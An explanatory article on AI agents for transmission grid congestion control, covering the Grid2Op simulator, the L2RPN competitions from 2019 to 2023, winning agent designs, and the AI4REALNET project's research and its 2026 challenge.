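# AI for power grid control in AI4REALNET: Grid2Op, the L2RPN competitions and the work of RTE and TenneT

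## The grid control problem, the Grid2Op simulator and the project

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations and large wind and solar plants to the local networks that supply homes and businesses. A transmission system operator (TSO), such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands, runs the grid and is responsible for its security. Staff in the TSO's control room monitor the grid around the clock and intervene when part of it nears its limits. Since 2019, RTE has invited AI researchers to try the same job in simulation through a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) and, from 2020, an open-source simulator called Grid2Op. AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, uses Grid2Op to develop AI that helps operators decide what to do.

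### What a control room does about congestion

Power divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics, so operators can influence the flows only indirectly and cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. A line that carries more current than its thermal limit overheats, sags towards the ground and may damage equipment, so it is often better to disconnect the line than to leave it in service. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, and in the worst case the failures cascade into a blackout. The usual measure of this risk is the line loading ρ, the current on a line divided by its thermal limit; a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded.

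A grid is congested when one or more lines carry more than their limit, or would do so after a fault. Potential overloads count because the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. Operators therefore have to consider many possible faults, and may need to act even when every line is below its limit. Congestion management is the most critical and time-consuming part of an operator's work, according to the *Power Grid 101 notebook*, a tutorial from the L2RPN starting kit.

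The work is still largely manual. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers think of a possible remedy, test it in a simulation tool and try another if it fails, with little automated help in finding candidates. They take preventive actions when they can foresee a problem, and keep remedial actions ready to use in real time. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will trip in ten minutes and a power plant needs seven to change its output, the operator has three minutes to decide.

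Operators have three main remedies, which differ greatly in cost. In redispatch, the TSO orders some generators to produce less and others more, and generally has to compensate them. Curtailment cuts the output of wind or solar plants below what the weather allows, so another plant must replace the cheap, carbon-free energy that is lost. A topology action changes the network by switching a line on or off, or by splitting a substation so that its elements no longer all connect to each other, using circuit breakers the TSO already owns. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) notes that such breakers often survive tens of thousands of operations, so one more costs almost nothing.

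### A worked example

In a simple example, two lines connect substations A and B. Generators G1 and G2 at A produce 75 MW each, and a load at B consumes all 150 MW. Line 1 has a reactance of 1 and a limit of 80 MW, and line 2 has a reactance of 2 and a limit of 100 MW. The DC approximation is a linear simplification that ignores losses, reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. Under this approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance.

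Both lines run between the same two points, so they have the same angle difference, δ. The flows δ/1 and δ/2 must add up to 150 MW, which gives δ = 100. Line 1 carries 100 MW and line 2 carries 50 MW. Line 1 is overloaded at ρ = 100/80 = 1.25, while line 2 uses only half its capacity.

Moving output between G1 and G2 does not help, because both feed the same point. Line 1 always carries two thirds of the power leaving A, so the total would have to fall to 120 MW to bring line 1 within its limit. A TSO that relied on redispatch would have to pay a plant on B's side of the lines, if one existed, to supply 30 MW.

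Suppose that substation A has two busbars, the metal conductors to which its elements connect. The operator puts G1 and line 1 on one busbar and G2 and line 2 on the other, with no link between them. Each generator's power can then leave through only one line, so each line carries 75 MW. The loadings become 75/80 = 0.94 and 75/100 = 0.75. This removes the overload without changing either generator's output.

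The split makes a line failure more serious. If line 1 trips, G1 is disconnected and B immediately loses half its supply. The original arrangement was not N-1 secure either, because losing line 1 would push 150 MW onto line 2 (ρ = 1.5) and losing line 2 would push 150 MW onto line 1 (ρ = 1.88). But operators usually have a few minutes to respond to an overloaded line, and they would have none if G1 were disconnected. To satisfy N-1 without a split, A could send no more than 80 MW, and the other 70 MW would have to come from elsewhere at extra cost.

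### Why the choice is combinatorial

A substation with d elements and two busbars allows 2^d assignments. Swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing electrically, so half of these are mirror images and 2^(d−1) remain. Substation A has four elements and therefore eight arrangements:

| Arrangement at A | Line 1 (MW) | Line 2 (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four elements together | 100 | 50 | Line 1 overloaded |
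| G1 with line 1, G2 with line 2 | 75 | 75 | Within limits |
| G1 with line 2, G2 with line 1 | 75 | 75 | Within limits |
| Line 1 alone, the rest together | 0 | 150 | Line 2 overloaded |
| Line 2 alone, the rest together | 150 | 0 | Line 1 overloaded |
| G1 alone, the rest together | – | – | G1 stranded |
| G2 alone, the rest together | – | – | G2 stranded |
| Both generators together, both lines together | – | – | B blacked out |

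Only two of the eight solve the problem, and a person can find them in a minute. Real grids are harder because the number of possible arrangements multiplies with each substation. Three substations with four, six and eight elements have 8 × 32 × 128 = 32,768 joint arrangements. The Grid2Op documentation lists a small practice grid with 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Each line has two ends, so the grid has 57 connection points, spread over 14 substations. That makes 2^(57−14) = 2^43 joint arrangements, or nearly nine trillion, including illegal ones.

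The effects are also hard to predict, since a split in one place can raise the flow on a line far away. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains why conventional optimisation has struggled. With every topology choice included, the problem is non-convex, mixes discrete and continuous decisions, and is NP-hard. Most research has considered only line switching. Methods that handle bus splitting tend to cover few substations, rely on the DC approximation, or solve a single snapshot, although the operator faces a whole day of linked decisions. These limitations are a reasonable argument for trying reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of choices, but the problem may turn out to be hard for RL too.

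### One step of Grid2Op

Grid2Op simulates grid operation in steps, normally five minutes of grid time apart, so a simulated day has 288 steps. A program called an agent acts as the operator. A separate solver, not Grid2Op itself, computes the power flows. Prepared time series supply the demand and generation for each step, and one run with a fixed set of series is called a scenario. According to the Linux Foundation, the solver can be PandaPower, which researchers favour, or PowSyBl, which comes from industry. RTE developed Grid2Op, and RTE's Benjamin Donnot publishes the releases. It is now an early-stage project of LF Energy, the foundation's energy branch.

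At the start of each step, the agent observes the state of the whole grid, including line loadings, generator outputs, demand, the busbar of every element, and any planned maintenance. It does not know future demand or generation exactly. It then proposes an action, which may split or merge a substation, switch a line, redispatch or curtail generators, or charge or discharge storage. It can also do nothing, which is usually the right choice when no line is near its limit.

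Grid2Op then checks whether the action is legal. By default, an agent may change one substation and one line per step. Grid2Op's *Introduction*, a tutorial for new users, explains that a human operator would not work on more than one or two substations at a time. This rule reduces the number of possible topology actions from the product of the number of arrangements at each substation to their sum, but a 36-substation grid from the competitions still offers about 65,000. After acting on a line or substation, the agent must also wait a number of steps, called a cooldown, before acting on it again. Grid2Op replaces an illegal action with no action, so the agent loses its turn.

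The environment then advances by five minutes. It reads the new demand and generation, applies the action along with any maintenance or fault, and runs the solver on the result. Generators can change their output only by a limited amount per step, so a large redispatch takes several steps, whereas a split takes effect immediately.

Once the flows are known, Grid2Op updates a counter for every overloaded line. By default, Grid2Op trips a line after two steps above its limit, and the line then stays out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. A very high overload trips a line at once. In the worked example, an agent that did nothing would lose line 1 after about ten minutes. All 150 MW would move to line 2, which would also overload and trip, and B would lose power. If an agent split substation A in time, the counter for line 1 would return to zero.

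Finally, the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the step. The researcher chooses the formula, for example one that favours low line loadings or low costs. An RL agent learns a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to maximise the expected sum of γ^t·r_t over the scenario, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The scenario ends early, in a "game over", if a load or generator loses its connection, if the grid breaks into separate islands, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. Since version 1.11.0, a researcher can let a run continue after an agent disconnects a load or generator, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* shows this option is off by default.

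Before committing to an action, an agent can call the simulate function, which estimates the grid's next state if the agent took that action. Agents can thus test dozens of candidate actions and choose the best, much as engineers do with their own tools. Of the winning agents in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, only one, from 2019, did not use such a check. The others were all partly search programs, however much their neural networks contributed, which matters greatly when interpreting the field's results.

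### The opponent, and what the simulator leaves out

On their own, these rules test the grid only in its current state, with all elements in service (N-0). A component called the opponent makes the test stricter by disconnecting lines without warning, as a falling tree or a cyberattack might. In the worked example, the game would continue after the split until the opponent disconnected line 1, and would then end immediately. These attacks push agents towards secure arrangements, but they test only a few faults, whereas the N-1 rule covers the loss of any one element. An agent can therefore keep the grid in an insecure state for hours without penalty if the line whose loss would end the game happens to stay in service.

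One version of Grid2Op also scores an agent on how well it predicts its own failures. At each step, the agent can raise an alert for a line to signal that it expects to fail if it loses that line. It is scored only after an attack. If it survives the following steps (12 in the documentation's example), it gets +1 if it had raised no alert and −1 if it had. If it fails, it gets +2 if it had raised an alert and −10 if it had not. With a probability p of failure, raising an alert scores 3p − 1 on average and staying silent scores 1 − 11p, so an alert is the better choice when p exceeds 1/7. The scoring therefore tolerates a fair number of false alarms, perhaps more than a busy control room would.

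Grid2Op leaves out much of real grid operation. It covers decisions that a human could take on a scale of minutes and mostly omits the faster automatic controls. The environment handles voltage and the overall balance of supply and demand, so the agent can concentrate on congestion. Observations are complete and exact, while real measurements contain noise and gaps. The simulate function normally uses the same kind of solver as the simulated grid, so its errors come mainly from imperfect forecasts, whereas an engineer's model of a real grid can also misrepresent the grid itself.

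Some simplifications make Grid2Op's task harder than operating a real grid. A real operator can limit consumption in one area to protect the rest of the grid, but in Grid2Op the loss of a single load normally ends the run. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can find useful actions under these rules, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a control room. According to the Grid2Op documentation, the software is a research testbed that nobody has tested in production.

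### AI4REALNET and its two power use cases

AI4REALNET stands for "AI for REAL-world NETwork operation". It covers electricity, railways and air traffic, three networks that people have traditionally run and that researchers can simulate. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funds it, with a contribution from Switzerland. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates the work under Ricardo Bessa. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation to LF Energy in February 2026, gives the budget as €3,999,976.25. This modest sum for three sectors pays for research and prototypes rather than new control-room systems.

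RTE and TenneT contribute the grid operators' perspective to the power strand. RTE supplies Grid2Op and knowledge of how a national grid behaves, and has worked with INESC TEC on generating realistic scenarios for the simulator. It was already interested in an AI assistant before the project began. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), all at RTE, argued that the established style of supervision could not scale up because operators faced too much information and too many separate applications. The problem is urgent for TenneT because it expects Dutch energy consumption to grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. TenneT's researchers have co-written several of the project's studies of topology agents. TenneT also has GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A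 Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO control room.

The research partners mostly build agents. The publication list in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, shows roughly who does what. Fraunhofer IEE, a German energy research institute, leads work on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy the choices of an expert or of a slower search program. Politecnico di Milano divides the grid among several cooperating RL agents so that no agent has to learn the whole action space. The Viennese company enliteAI brings experience from the competitions, where its team won in 2022, and from later work on fitting such an agent into operators' existing routines.

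The project's industrial partners defined two power grid use cases in its deliverable on framework and use cases. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes them as follows.

- **An assistant for managing congestion.** It oversees the transmission grid using live measurements and the control room's energy management tools, identifies problems and sorts them for human attention. When it anticipates trouble it alerts the operator and states its confidence, without sending so many alerts that the operator loses focus. It recommends topology changes, redispatch and curtailment of renewables.
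- **Transfer of that assistant from simulation to real operation ("Sim2Real").** This use case covers conditions that a clean simulation lacks. Data may be noisy or partly missing, and the assistant must cope with that uncertainty. Where the gaps are too large for it to act with full autonomy, the human operator can supply the missing information.

In the congestion use case, the operator makes the decision. An agent that keeps a simulated grid running for a month meets only part of the requirement, because the assistant must also warn early, indicate how uncertain it is and give advice that a person can check before the deadline for deciding. The Sim2Real use case is more demanding, and standard Grid2Op cannot test it because its observations are complete and exact. Researchers have to add noise and gaps to the observations themselves and guess what real ones look like.

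## The L2RPN competitions of 2019 to 2023 and the agents that won them

Entrants to an L2RPN competition train an agent on their own computers and submit its code to a server, which tests the agent on scenarios they have not seen. RTE and its partners ran the first competition in 2019 on a grid of 14 substations. By 2022 the grid had 118 substations, random line failures and a generation mix intended to reflect 2050. Most editions are named after the conference that hosted them (IJCNN, WCCI, NeurIPS or ICAPS).

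| Edition | Grid | What was new | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN 2019 | 14 substations | Topology actions only, no faults | Spare line capacity; zero after a blackout | Geirina |
| WCCI 2020 | 36 substations | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 actions | Above 0 if better than do-nothing | KAIST |
| NeurIPS 2020, robustness | 36 substations | Opponent, redispatch | Operating cost; 0 for do-nothing, 80 for finishing | Baidu (59.26) |
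| NeurIPS 2020, adaptability | 118 substations | Unknown energy mixes, 10–30% renewable | As for robustness | Baidu (51.06) |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 substations | Alarms to the operator | 70% operating cost, 30% alarms | xd_silly (57.45) |
| WCCI 2022 | 118 substations | Storage, under 3% fossil generation | Operating cost, with a penalty on fossil fuel | enliteAI |
| Delft 2023 | 118 substations | Repeat of WCCI 2022 | As in 2022 | Not on the competition page |
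| Paris region 2023 | 138 kV and 345 kV grid with storage | Carbon emissions, alerts | Operation, low-carbon generation and alerts | Probably La Javaness |

### From a toy grid to a realistic one

The 2019 grid was the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test case. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that they left out faults and maintenance because on such a small grid these would mostly have made the scenarios impossible to solve. At each step an agent earned 1 − ρ² points for every line below its limit and nothing for an overloaded one. Relieving a heavily loaded line therefore added more to the score than relieving a lightly loaded one. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 added 0.17 points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 added 0.05. A blackout reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

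About 100 people signed up, and only three teams finished all ten test scenarios, each lasting one to three days. All three used machine learning. Geirina's winning agent estimated the value of each action with a neural network, then checked the best candidates in the simulator. The runner-up, Learning_RL, used its network's choice without checking it. When the organisers later ran both agents on month-long scenarios, Geirina's failed five times and Learning_RL's eleven times.

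The organisers also built an "oracle", a planner that knew the whole future of each scenario. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, Geirina's agent scored between 47 and 93. The oracle acted every two or three steps, while most of the agents acted only occasionally. These agents had learned to avoid blackouts but not to keep improving the flows.

WCCI 2020 moved to a larger test grid, a 36-substation portion of the IEEE 118-bus system. KAIST's winning agent learned which topology to aim for and left the individual switching actions to a separate planning step. It also reconnected any disconnected line as soon as the competition allowed, a simple rule that most later entrants copied.

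The NeurIPS 2020 competition had two tracks. The robustness track introduced an opponent that targeted heavily loaded lines. In the adaptability track, agents trained on several energy mixes and then had to handle mixes they had not seen. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a scoring scale on which an immediate blackout scored −100, matching the do-nothing agent scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. Another 20 points were available for cutting operating costs further, but nobody earned any. A team from Baidu with no background in power systems won both tracks. Nine of the 24 robustness scenarios went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. Seven adaptability scenarios also went unfinished, all with a renewable share of 27% or more.

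### The recipe that strong agents share

By the end of 2020 the leading entries had converged on much the same design, whatever their learning algorithm.

The winning teams first cut the list of actions their agents could choose from. A search program tries every action on thousands of congested grid states and keeps the actions that help most often. In the NeurIPS competition, every top-ten team cut its list to fewer than about 1,000 actions, and Huawei's robustness agent used 208.

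They also left the grid alone most of the time. Below a loading threshold, which Geirina had set at 80% in 2019, the agents did nothing or returned the grid step by step to its original topology. Above it, they used a learned policy to rank the remaining actions, simulated the highest-ranked few, and carried out the one that left the lowest loading.

Huawei's team tested each stage of its robustness entry, which gives a rough measure of how much the learned policy added. Plain search over the short list scored 40 to 45 points. A network that imitated the search scored about 40, and further training by RL brought it close to 50. But in the adaptability track, Huawei entered a program with no learning, which simulated an ordered list of 200 actions. It scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu.

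The 2022 results were similar. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second- and third-placed agents had no learned component. The runners-up had tried RL, but it could not beat their brute-force search. Learning has helped the very best entries, but most of the performance seems to come from a good short list and an accurate simulator.

### Warning the operator before a failure

Even the best of these agents blacked out the grid in many scenarios, and the rules did not require them to give any warning. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) assumed that operators would stay in charge for the foreseeable future. They designed the ICAPS 2021 edition around an agent that requests help when its confidence in its actions is low.

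To raise an alarm, an agent had to name one of three areas of the grid and use one unit of an "attention budget", a simple model of how often an operator can be interrupted. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units per day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

Alarms counted only if they came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which leaves the operator time to study the problem. The alarm score for each scenario worked as follows:

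- 100 points if the agent avoided a blackout;
- up to 100 points if it failed after a valid alarm, less a third if it named the wrong area;
- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm.

The published formula deducts points in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, but the reported scores fit a squared penalty. The winning team, xd_silly, once raised an alarm 20 minutes before a blackout, 15 minutes off the ideal. It received 42.7 points, which equals 100 × (1 − (15/25)²) × 2/3. The factor of 2/3 applies because the team named the wrong area.

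xd_silly's agent planned up to four actions ahead, using a neural network to predict line flows, and raised an alarm only if no sequence cleared the overload. It and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 week-long scenarios. xd_silly gave valid warning of five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina of four of its eight. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right area, where guessing would have got about three.

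False alarms were common too. The agent from xd_silly averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it ran, and correctly announced five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to investigate each one.

Marot and colleagues then attached the same simple alarm rule to two other agents, a do-nothing agent and a capable one that relied heavily on simulation. They ran each on 24 scenarios, and both agents failed every one. The rule gave valid warning of 14 of the do-nothing agent's failures but only 10 of the capable agent's. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised the counts to 21 and 13. A more capable agent may therefore not be easier to supervise, because it deals with the predictable problems itself and its remaining failures tend to be sudden, often just after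 an attack on a line.

### How enliteAI won in 2022

The next edition changed the mix of power plants, with wind and solar now making up about 40%. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the competition's design paper, points to RTE's long-term scenarios for France, all of which rely mainly on nuclear and renewable energy. The grid had 186 lines, 62 generators and 7 storage units, and it allowed 72,958 topology actions.

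enliteAI adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, first used brute force to find the 2,000 most useful actions. Training then went as follows.

1. While every line stays below 98% of its limit, the agent does nothing or restores the original topology.
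2. When a line passes 98%, the agent starts a search tree from the current state. Each branch is a topology action, followed by simulated time until a line next passes 98%. One branch can therefore cover many hours.
3. At each fork the search follows the action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)). Q is the average result of the action so far, P is the probability that the neural network gives it, N(a) counts how often the search has tried it, and N is the total for the fork. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
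4. When the search reaches a new state, it estimates the state's value by assuming that the current reward will continue. It then passes this estimate back up the tree to update the averages.
5. The search stops once it has found enough actions that lead to a long quiet period, or a path to the end of the week. The agent takes the action whose branch kept the grid running longest.
6. The network trains to predict these choices, which gives the next search a better P.

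Stopping early let enliteAI train on 64 processor cores and one graphics card, whereas DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

A second program handles redispatch and curtailment. It samples many possible adjustments, simulates them, and samples again around the best. If a topology action alone brings every line below 98% of its capacity, the combined agent uses it, because it costs nothing. Otherwise it tries redispatch alone. If that fails, it takes the neural network's five top-ranked topology actions, works out a redispatch for each, and uses the pair that leaves the least congestion. The top-ranked action was the best one to combine with redispatch in only 65% of cases.

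Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 52 week-long scenarios, each with ten different patterns of attack:

| Agent | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment per step (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.2% | 0 |
| Network's first choice, no simulation | 50.4% | 0 |
| Brute-force simulation of the short list | 61.1% | 0 |
| Best of the network's top 25 after simulation | 65.3% | 0 |
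| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 988.6 |
| Tree search that can see the future | 76.9% | 0 |
| Network's top five plus redispatch | 82.1% | 396.2 |

The network alone performed worse than brute force. When a simulator checked its suggestions, it performed slightly better than brute force and took 34 milliseconds per step instead of 153. The best agent used tree search only to train the network.

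The most useful result for a grid operator is the 60% cut in redispatch and curtailment. The comparison is inexact because each agent's average covers only the steps it survived, and the combined agent survived more of them. The combined agent still lost almost a fifth of the total operating time, on a simulated grid whose line failures were drawn from a fixed list.

### Two separate competitions in 2023

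L2RPN ran twice in 2023, and later papers have confused the two editions. The smaller one repeated the 2022 task and had a first prize of €1,500. According to the flyer for TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023), it was open only to students and researchers in the Netherlands. RTE's Benjamin Donnot helped TU Delft organise it. The competition page, CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), lists its phases and rewards but no winner.

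RTE and the Île-de-France region around Paris launched the larger edition, with a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). Agents had to limit the carbon emissions that their interventions caused. They also had to alert the operator when the grid needed closer supervision, according to conference slides from the World Energy & Meteorology Council (WEMC, 2023).

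La Javaness probably won the Paris-region challenge, though the evidence is entrants' accounts and a survey, not an announcement by the organisers. Van der Sar and colleagues list two French companies, La Javaness and Artelys, as first and second at Delft, which is very unlikely given the entry rules. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes the Paris-region grid, and *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* also names the Paris-region challenge.

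La Javaness used a familiar approach. Three search programs produced a shortlist of actions: one searched for remedies to ordinary overloads, one for remedies during an attack, and one for actions that would reduce the impact of a future attack. An RL agent chose from the shortlist, and a conventional optimiser handled redispatch. Artelys built a very similar agent.

### Back to 14 substations

Many researchers still use the 2019 grid because training on it takes little compute. In August 2026 a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used it to find out which parts of enliteAI's method matter (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*). They started with 405 actions and removed those that mirrored others, which left 203. Each scenario lasted 28 days, or 8,064 steps.

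The do-nothing agent survived 10.5% of the steps on average. The best agent based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL method that changes the policy in small increments, reached 91.8%. Tree search reached 92.8% with enliteAI's reward and 98.4% with a much simpler one. These percentages average the best point of each training run, so they somewhat overstate the learned agents' performance. Tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for PPO.

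The two rewards differ in how much information they give the agent. enliteAI's is e^(−u − 0.5n), where n is the number of disconnected lines and u grows with line loading. With no lines disconnected and a highest loading of 0.9, u is 0.4 and the reward is 0.67. The simpler reward is 1 if the grid is still running and 0 if it has failed or the agent has tried an illegal action. Zetto and colleagues suggest that enliteAI's reward steers the search away from actions that temporarily raise loadings but save the grid later.

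Other simplifications did little harm or even helped. An agent given only line loadings learned faster than one given all the observations. A search without neural network guidance survived almost as long as the guided version (7,220 steps against 7,250) and needed less training. Cutting the action list from 203 to 82 made results worse. Heavy pruning is common, but 203 actions are few enough to search without it.

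An even simpler controller can do well on this grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a PPO agent and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to its choices in stressed situations. The tree finished 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the PPO agent and 3 for the do-nothing agent. The PPO agent had not finished learning and picked its actions partly at random, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state. Without a test in which the PPO agent always takes its most probable action, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing that randomness.

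The tree also shows that this grid requires few decisions. The teacher mostly chose two actions, at substations 3 and 8. An earlier agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues completed 96.5% of week-long scenarios on a version of the same grid by acting only at substations 1, 3 and 8.

A 14-substation grid is therefore good for comparing design choices, since a team can train dozens of variants and inspect what each one does. But it is a poor guide to how the same methods will perform on a larger grid. Tree search nearly solved the small grid, but enliteAI's version survived only 76.9% of the steps on a 118-substation grid under attack, even though it could see future conditions. The small grid is also a weak test of N-1 security. The organisers left faults out of it in 2019 because so many would have been unsurvivable. Two successor benchmarks built on Grid2Op, RL2Grid and the multi-agent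 MARL2Grid-TR, offer standard tasks on a range of grids, so researchers can compare algorithms without waiting for another competition.

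## The project's own agents and its 2026 open challenge

Agents in the L2RPN competitions relied heavily on search programs, which have to simulate hundreds or thousands of actions each time a line nears its limit. A neural network that imitates such a program can rank the same actions almost at once. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues at Fraunhofer IEE and TenneT investigated what the network should imitate. They tested their agents on the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition.

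### Learning from every good action

The expert in this study is a greedy search program, which looks only one step ahead. When any line passes 90% of its limit, the program simulates 2,030 topology actions and takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. Of these actions, 2,000 come from enliteAI's winning entry, and RTE selected the other 30.

Imitation learning normally keeps only the expert's final choice, called a hard label. If one action would leave the busiest line at 85% of its limit and another at 86%, a hard label marks the first as correct and the second as just as wrong as an action that blacks out the grid. The neural network learns from only one result even though the expert has simulated every action.

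Hassouna and colleagues used soft labels, which divide the credit among all actions. If action a leaves the busiest line at a loading of ρ_max, its effectiveness is e_a = 1 − ρ_max. Its share is exp(e_a/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, with τ set to 0.01. Each extra percentage point of loading divides an action's share by about 2.7. If three actions leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95%, their shares are 73%, 27% and 0.003%. The researchers trained the network to reproduce these shares.

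The team also compared an ordinary feedforward network with a graph neural network. The feedforward network receives the grid's measurements as one long list and has to learn which of them belong together. The graph neural network receives them as a graph in which every generator, load, storage unit and line end is a node, and links join the nodes that are electrically connected. Each of its four graph layers updates every node with information from its neighbours and learns which neighbours to weight most. The final layers combine the nodes into a score for each action.

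In operation, the agent waits until a line's loading passes 90%. It then works down the network's ranking of actions, simulates each one, and carries out the first that brings every line below 90%. If none does, it takes no action. A more cautious version takes the ten top-ranked actions and simulates each with the failure of one line at a time, leaving out one failure that always causes a cascade. It then picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading.

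The test covered 52 week-long scenarios, each repeated with 20 random seeds. On the L2RPN scale, finishing every scenario scores 80.

| Agent | Mean score | Median steps survived (of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy expert | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| RL agent | 39.4 | 1,026 |
| RL agent with a search for robust topologies | 41.8 | 1,263 |
| Feedforward network, hard labels | 37.5 | 1,020 |
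| Feedforward network, soft labels | 40.7 | 1,113 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Graph network, soft labels, N-1 check | 44.4 | 1,299 |

With hard labels, both networks did about as well as the expert. Soft labels improved the feedforward network by 3.2 points and the graph network by 5.6. The graph network outperformed the feedforward network by less than a point with hard labels and by about three points with soft ones.

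Hassouna and colleagues suggest that a student network can outperform the greedy expert it learned from because the expert often picks an action that is best for the next five minutes but leaves the grid in a fragile arrangement. A network trained on all the scores learns which actions work in many situations and ranks those higher. The results fit this explanation, because the hard-label networks used the same run-time rules and gained almost nothing.

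The published gain of 17% over the expert is for the version with the N-1 check, which the expert did not have. Without the check, the gain is 16% and the lead over the stronger RL agent is two points, less than the three or four points by which scores varied between seeds. Part of the progress came from a software correction. Grid2Op had rejected any busbar action that assigned a disconnected line to a busbar, so one lost line could block every action at both of its substations. Correcting this raised the weaker RL agent's score by 2.3 points. The table shows both RL agents after the correction.

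CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report up to September 2025, credits the agent with "ensuring explainability and safety". The experiments measured scores and survival, but not whether a person could understand the agent's advice. More than half of the best version's runs ended in a blackout, typically after about four and a half days. All these agents could change only the grid's topology, so redispatch might have prevented some of the blackouts.

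### Dividing the grid among several agents

A single neural network has to rank every action on the grid, and larger grids have more actions. Two other project teams divided this work among several agents, though both tested only on a 14-substation grid. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) at TenneT gave each substation an agent that proposes an action, and trained a coordinator to choose among the proposals. Without line failures, their best version survived 7,854 of 8,064 steps, compared with 6,744 for a single RL agent. With an opponent disconnecting lines, it survived 1,122 steps, or about four days of a four-week scenario, compared with 517 for the single agent and 622 for greedy search. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues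 (2025) at Politecnico di Milano assigned an agent to each of the grid's 20 lines. A shared graph neural network gives each agent information about its surroundings, and a manager decides which agent acts. The system survived an average of 6,114 steps over ten test scenarios, compared with 647 for the do-nothing agent, and took 0.19 seconds per decision, compared with 2.56 for a simulation-based expert. But the manager still needs data from the whole grid, and the team did not compare survival with any other learned agent.

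### The 2026 challenge

AI4REALNET planned three open competitions for 2026, one each for power grids, railways and air traffic, according to INESC TEC's *[AI4REALNET] AI Competitions*, a notice for prospective entrants. The power competition revived L2RPN, last held in 2023.

In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam describe the challenge's rules and their own entry in detail. Two of the paper's four authors, Sandjai Bhulai and Alessandro Zocca, also wrote the survey of RL agents with Erica van der Sar. The challenge is based on the 2023 Paris-region edition. It uses a 118-bus grid with 186 lines and 62 generators, and each scenario lasts one week. At each step, an agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line in each of the grid's three regions.

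An opponent can attack 22 of the lines, with six in one region, ten in another and six in the third. Each region has its own hidden schedule, with attacks nominally 32 hours apart and lasting two hours on average. The opponent is more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, and is four times as likely to attack the most loaded line in a region as the least loaded one.

The score for a scenario is 0.8·C_op + 0.2·C_lc. The operation score C_op falls as losses, interventions and blackouts raise the cost of running the grid. As in 2022, an agent that does nothing gets an operation score of 0. The low-carbon score C_lc rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. Neither part rewards an agent for warning the operator, although the 2023 edition did and the project's own congestion use case requires such warnings.

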